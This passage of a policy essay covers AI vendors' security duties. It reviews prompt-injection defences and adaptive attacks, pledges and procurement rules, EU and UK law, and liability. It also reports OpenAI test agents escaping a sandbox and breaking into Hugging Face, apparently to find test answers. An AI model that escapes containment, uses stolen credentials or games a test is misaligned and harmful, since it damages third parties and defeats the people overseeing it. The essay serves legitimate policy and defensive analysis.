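Results also depend on how a vendor implements the idea. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified, CaMeL-style check on an agent that issues commands to an operating system, and the check made no measurable difference to how often attacks succeeded. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation, which left out most of CaMeL, but the result is a warning to system builders who plan to use a simplified version.

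Most of these tests used fixed attacks, which had made the broken defences of 2025 look strong. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences and five models with a program that repeatedly rewrites an attack based on whether the last attempt worked. Most of the defences either made the agent much less useful or were insecure, but some that limited the agent's actions held up. Attacks worked far more often when the user had told the agent to do whatever a message or document asked, because there was then no clear task to hold the agent to.

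Narisetty and colleagues tested one such defence, Progent, which checks every action against a set of permissions. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed specifically against Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They used one small model and one handmade attack, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. On present evidence, limiting an agent's actions is more dependable than trying to recognise malicious text, and it works best where the vendor can say in advance what the agent should do.

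### Removing flaws, containing them, or not shipping

Lai and Spring are right about the flaws that a vendor can remove. A vendor can choose a model file format that cannot carry hidden code, and it can stop giving an assistant access to every patient's record by default. It can also eliminate most memory-safety flaws from new code, as Android did. In each case, engineers can state a rule and have a machine enforce it.

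Vendors cannot yet eliminate prompt injection or stop specially designed images from fooling recognition models. They can only limit what an attacker gains from these weaknesses. Vendors can partly prevent leaks of training data. They may be unable to guarantee that a model will never reveal what it learned, but they can leave private records out of its training.

Containment can still count as secure by design, because the agencies ask for reasonable protection, not a flawless product. The practical test is to assume that the attacker controls everything the model produces and ask what the rest of the system would allow. If the hospital's assistant can only see free appointments and offer one to the patient, the worst outcome is a nuisance. An assistant that reads patients' emails, has access to all their records and can send messages anywhere could cause a massive privacy breach, which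 a warning in the manual would not prevent.

The start-up could remove the assistant's access to the records, its exposure to outsiders' text or its ability to send messages freely. Or it could keep all three and put a control like CaMeL's between them, if the control holds up against attackers who adapt to it. If the product would be useless under every one of these limits, the start-up should not ship it. The 2023 guidelines do not go this far, since they let a provider pass on the risks it cannot mitigate. David C comes closer when he writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs".

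Human clerks who read strangers' emails also fall for tricks, but companies limit what a clerk can do alone, and an attacker can try an automated system many more times. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, on coding tasks, in which the success rate of attacks rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 63.0% after a hundred. If a vendor sells the same agent to thousands of companies, attackers can also reuse a successful attack against all of them.

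The NCSC and CISA addressed acceptable uses in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which they wrote with the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and three other agencies. They still hold that AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems" and that secure by design applies to them, but they say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They acknowledge, however, that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

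That advice is sensible, but it leaves much of the decision to the customer. A vendor can sell an agent with broad access and expect each buyer to choose harmless tasks for it. The agencies do ask that agents, by default, stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. Their 2023 paper implies that the vendor should go further and ship the agent with narrow access and a loosening guide, and leave out any combination of powers it cannot adequately control.

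## What can make vendors comply

A vendor that ignores this advice and sells an agent with broad access faces no penalty under the 2023 guidelines. Governments have tried other ways to make vendors comply, from public promises to fines and lawsuits.

### The CISA pledge

CISA began with persuasion. In May 2024 it launched a pledge that set software companies seven goals for the following year:

- more use of multi-factor authentication
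- fewer default passwords
- fewer flaws of one or more whole classes
- more customers installing security patches
- a published policy for outsiders who report flaws
- complete and prompt CVE records
- better evidence for customers who investigate a break-in

CISA's Secure by Design pledge focuses on business software, including cloud services, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Promotes Secure by Design Principles with Industry Pledge*. That covers many AI products, but none of the pledge's goals addresses a weakness specific to AI.

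CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* is "not legally binding", and its signatories promise only a "good-faith effort". Under its terms, a company should publish any measurable progress it makes, but if it makes none, it is only encouraged to tell CISA what it tried. A company can therefore keep the pledge without making its products any safer.

CISA counted 68 signatories when its pledge launched and later more than 250. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* put the total at about 300 by April 2025. The evidence of results is much weaker. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* collects the companies' accounts of their own progress, and the agency says it doesn't endorse the companies or their products. Even an accurate report wouldn't show that the pledge caused the progress, because companies that already planned an improvement had the most reason to sign.

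Parts of the industry still thought CISA was going too far. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA originally wanted firmer commitments, but executives pushed back. Companies complained that the agency was effectively trying to regulate software security. In March 2025 BSA, a software trade group, urged the White House to stop "quasi-regulatory actions" on cybersecurity, though it didn't name CISA's campaign.

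Ari Schwartz, a former White House cyber official, defended the CISA team's work as "very pragmatic and constructive". The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, was happy that the agency had listened to companies. The text of the pledge is also good evidence against the charge, since CISA could not punish a company that refused to sign or made no progress. But the companies had some reason to worry, because a court could later treat a widely signed promise as evidence of what a reasonable vendor does.

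Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the senior advisers who ran the campaign, announced in April 2025 that they were leaving CISA. Bridget Bean, then acting director, said the agency's approach would "evolve" but that it remained committed to the principles. That month, a leaked memo indicated that CISA would stop supporting the CVE programme, which one of the seven goals depends on. Within hours, CISA extended the contract by about 11 months, Nextgov/FCW reported.

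CISA still publishes guidance, including its 2026 texts on agents and open-source software, but it seems to have lost its leading role in AI security. In October 2026 President Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to work with AI companies and critical infrastructure on AI's security risks. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. The administration's framework for working with developers of advanced AI is also voluntary, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*.

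### Government purchasing

A government can also refuse to buy insecure products. This affects other customers too, because a vendor that improves a product to win a federal contract will often sell the improved version to everyone.

The Biden administration required US agencies to get a self-attestation from vendors, a declaration that they followed secure development practices, before using certain software (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered a stricter version in which vendors would also send CISA evidence for their claims.

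President Trump removed the stricter version by executive order in June 2025. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Modifies Cybersecurity Requirements to Be Imposed on Federal Contractors* (2025) notes that the order also dropped an instruction to prioritise research on designing secure AI systems, but kept one on managing flaws in AI software.

The original requirement lasted until 23 January 2026, when Russell Vought, the White House budget director, rescinded it. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He has a point, since a self-attestation mostly shows what a vendor is willing to sign. But the administration had already abolished the stricter version, which was meant to fix that weakness.

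Agencies may still use the attestation form and may require vendors by contract to supply a software bill of materials on request. Vought makes each agency head "ultimately responsible" for the security of the software on the agency's network. Each agency therefore has to decide what to demand from vendors, which is nearly the opposite of what the White House wanted in 2023. The Defense Department can probably bargain with a large AI company, but a small agency has much less influence.

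Contractors can still be liable under the False Claims Act, according to Mondaq's *How Does Executive Order 14306 Shift the Cyber Strategy for Government Contractors*. That law lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that lies to get paid, and it applies to any AI vendor with a federal contract. However, it punishes false statements rather than weak security, so a vendor can lower its risk of liability by promising less about its security.

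### European product law

The European Union has gone furthest in turning secure by design into binding law. Where the table gives two maximum fines, the higher one generally applies.

| Law | Who must comply | When it applies | Who can act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Vendors of software and connected devices | Reporting since 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 | National authorities | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
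| AI Act, Article 15 | Vendors of "high-risk" AI systems | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
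| Revised Product Liability Directive | Vendors of almost any product, including software | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Injured people, through national courts | Compensation for the harm |

The Cyber Resilience Act makes several of the 2023 demands compulsory. Vendors must deliver products in a secure default configuration and keep fixing flaws for a support period, normally at least five years. A vendor that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours. Authorities can also order an unsafe product off the market, which may hurt a vendor more than a fine.

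The Act covers AI software that customers install, along with the vendor's own servers if the software needs them to work. A model developer that only offers other companies access to its model over the internet may fall largely outside the Act.

Prompt injection will be a difficult case. The Act requires products to come to market without "known exploitable vulnerabilities", and it is well known that language models can follow instructions hidden in the text they process. Read literally, the rule would ban almost any product that feeds text from strangers to a language model. But the Act ties its requirements to an assessment of the product's risks, so an authority could accept a product that limits the harm from such attacks well enough. Much will depend on how strictly authorities read those assessments.

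Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to change their behaviour, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. But few products count as high-risk. The hospital's appointment assistant probably doesn't, although a system that decides which emergency patients doctors see first does. Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's Parliament and Council agreed to postpone it to the dates in the table.

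The postponement did not affect Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful models to protect both the model and the computers it runs on, assess serious risks, and report serious incidents. This is the EU's most direct legal power over companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, though the Commission has been able to fine them only since August.

Under the revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless. Poor cybersecurity can make a product defective, and a vendor cannot use a contract to escape liability. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damaged property or lost personal data. If an attacker steals patients' records through a hospital's AI assistant, the hospital cannot claim under the directive, and patients cannot claim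 for the loss of privacy alone.

### Britain's Code and Bill

The UK's AI security code remains voluntary. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would mainly cover organisations that run essential services and some of their suppliers. It would apply to an AI vendor chiefly if a regulator designated the vendor as a critical supplier, and the vendor could then be fined up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

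In October 2026 ministers announced that they might extend these plans. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government "will explore" strengthening parts of the Bill, including against AI systems that evade human oversight. It will also look at how companies could report near misses. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, used firmer wording than the government, reporting that there "will" be amendments to the Bill covering AI risks.

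Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the effect of a reporting duty would depend on whom it covers and how it defines an incident. She said it would achieve little unless companies monitored their agents closely enough to notice incidents as they happen.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told AI companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." That is firmer than the 2023 guidelines, but for now it is only a request.

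### Should victims be able to sue?

A regulator has to find a problem before it can impose a fine, and the fine does not normally go to the victim. Liability lets victims sue for compensation themselves. In the United States, these suits seldom succeed against software vendors, because the licence customers accept usually disclaims responsibility for flaws.

In her 2023 speech, Easterly proposed a law that would stop vendors from disclaiming liability by contract and hold software for critical infrastructure to a higher standard of care. In return, a "safe harbor" would shield companies from liability if they develop and maintain their products securely. Congress has not enacted the proposal.

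The main advantage of liability is that it would give vendors a commercial reason to comply, which the pledge lacks. If vendors have to pay for break-ins, security work can save them money, and rivals that rush to market face the same costs later. Courts can also deal with kinds of carelessness that no regulator thought to ban.

Critics object that the standard would be vague. Lostri and Sherman found that their interviewees broadly agreed on what security by design means but agreed less on how to do it. Experts at several companies also worried that regulators tend towards a "check-the-box" approach, in which a vendor could complete the list and then stop thinking about security. The vagueness seems manageable for ordinary software, since a court can decide that a shared default password is careless without a complete theory of security.

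The objection is more serious for AI. Defences against prompt injection have looked strong against a fixed set of attacks and then failed against attackers who adapted. A safe harbour that accepted tests against fixed attacks would protect vendors whose products are not secure.

A lawsuit that a large company could easily afford could also bankrupt a start-up, and volunteers who give their code away might stop for fear of being sued. The White House's 2023 strategy sought to protect volunteers by placing responsibility on the company that builds their code into a commercial product. The EU directive similarly exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. Neither clearly settles what should happen when a rich company publishes its model's weights for business reasons.

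Liability might also slow innovation. Some of that delay is intended, because vendors would do security work before release instead of putting it off. But vendors might abandon useful products, such as AI agents, only because nobody can yet estimate the risk.

If a safe harbour makes careful vendors immune from liability, victims must pay for the damage those vendors could not prevent. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues for a stricter rule, which American law applies to "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting with explosives. Anyone who carries out such an activity must pay for the damage it causes, however careful they were. The paper argues that this rule should cover advanced AI because it creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully mitigate.

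This seems the better rule for residual risk. A vendor that expects to pay for such harm has a reason to hold back a product that is too dangerous to be worth selling, and careful vendors would still pay less because they would cause fewer accidents. But the rule would burden small companies even more, so it is easier to defend for the few developers of the most powerful models than for everyone who builds on them.

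### The Hugging Face break-in

Porcaro was writing in July 2026 about an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out that month. OpenAI was testing experimental models for their hacking ability when agents running on them escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

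About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the lawsuit California filed on 16 November. Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the answers to the test, and says they accessed five customer datasets.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to the complaint's figures as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity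 failures* (2026).

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. Even if other labs have identified the same challenge, OpenAI may still have failed to watch its own tests, as charged, but a judgment against one company would probably not solve the problem.

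The 2023 texts hardly cover a case like this. They ask vendors to protect customers from outside attackers, but here a vendor's own models attacked another company before those models went on sale. The guidelines call for security testing before release but say little about the danger the tests themselves may pose to others. Bonta nevertheless uses the reasoning behind secure by design, arguing that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

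No law directly addresses such attacks, so California relies on two general ones. It alleges unfair business practices, including misleading statements about safety, and a public nuisance (interference with rights that a community shares). The state wants court orders to end both, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits, and a $2,500 penalty for each violation by each of the two defendants.

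If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would come to only $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every person OpenAI had misled. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

Four nonprofit groups make similar claims against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The groups cite other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. Private groups cannot collect civil penalties under this law, and they must show that they lost money or property themselves.

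Existing US law may offer no clear way to make vendors comply, as Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Prosecutors could try to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But it mostly punishes people who break in knowingly or intentionally, and it would be hard to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face.

Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in had to be reported under the Act, but future break-ins may not have to be. A duty to report also does not compensate the victim.

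### Proposals for new rules

US lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether existing law is enough to hold AI companies liable for hacks by their agents or Congress should pass new laws, Johnson reports. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient, even though his company was the victim of the attack. His view is less convincing because lawyers disagree about which existing law applies.

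The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants lawmakers to base any new rules on established security practice (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, *EFF to Lawmakers*, 2026). In November, McKinney and Python (2026) argued in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that the recent break-ins would probably not have happened if AI companies had taken basic precautions when they tested models on systems connected to the internet. They also blamed inadequate monitoring for companies' long delays in noticing most of the incidents.

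This partly answers the complaint about vague standards. Engineers have long known how to isolate a test system and watch its connections, so a court or regulator could hold AI companies to those practices now. Researchers can meanwhile work on harder, unsolved problems, such as how to make a language model ignore every hidden instruction.
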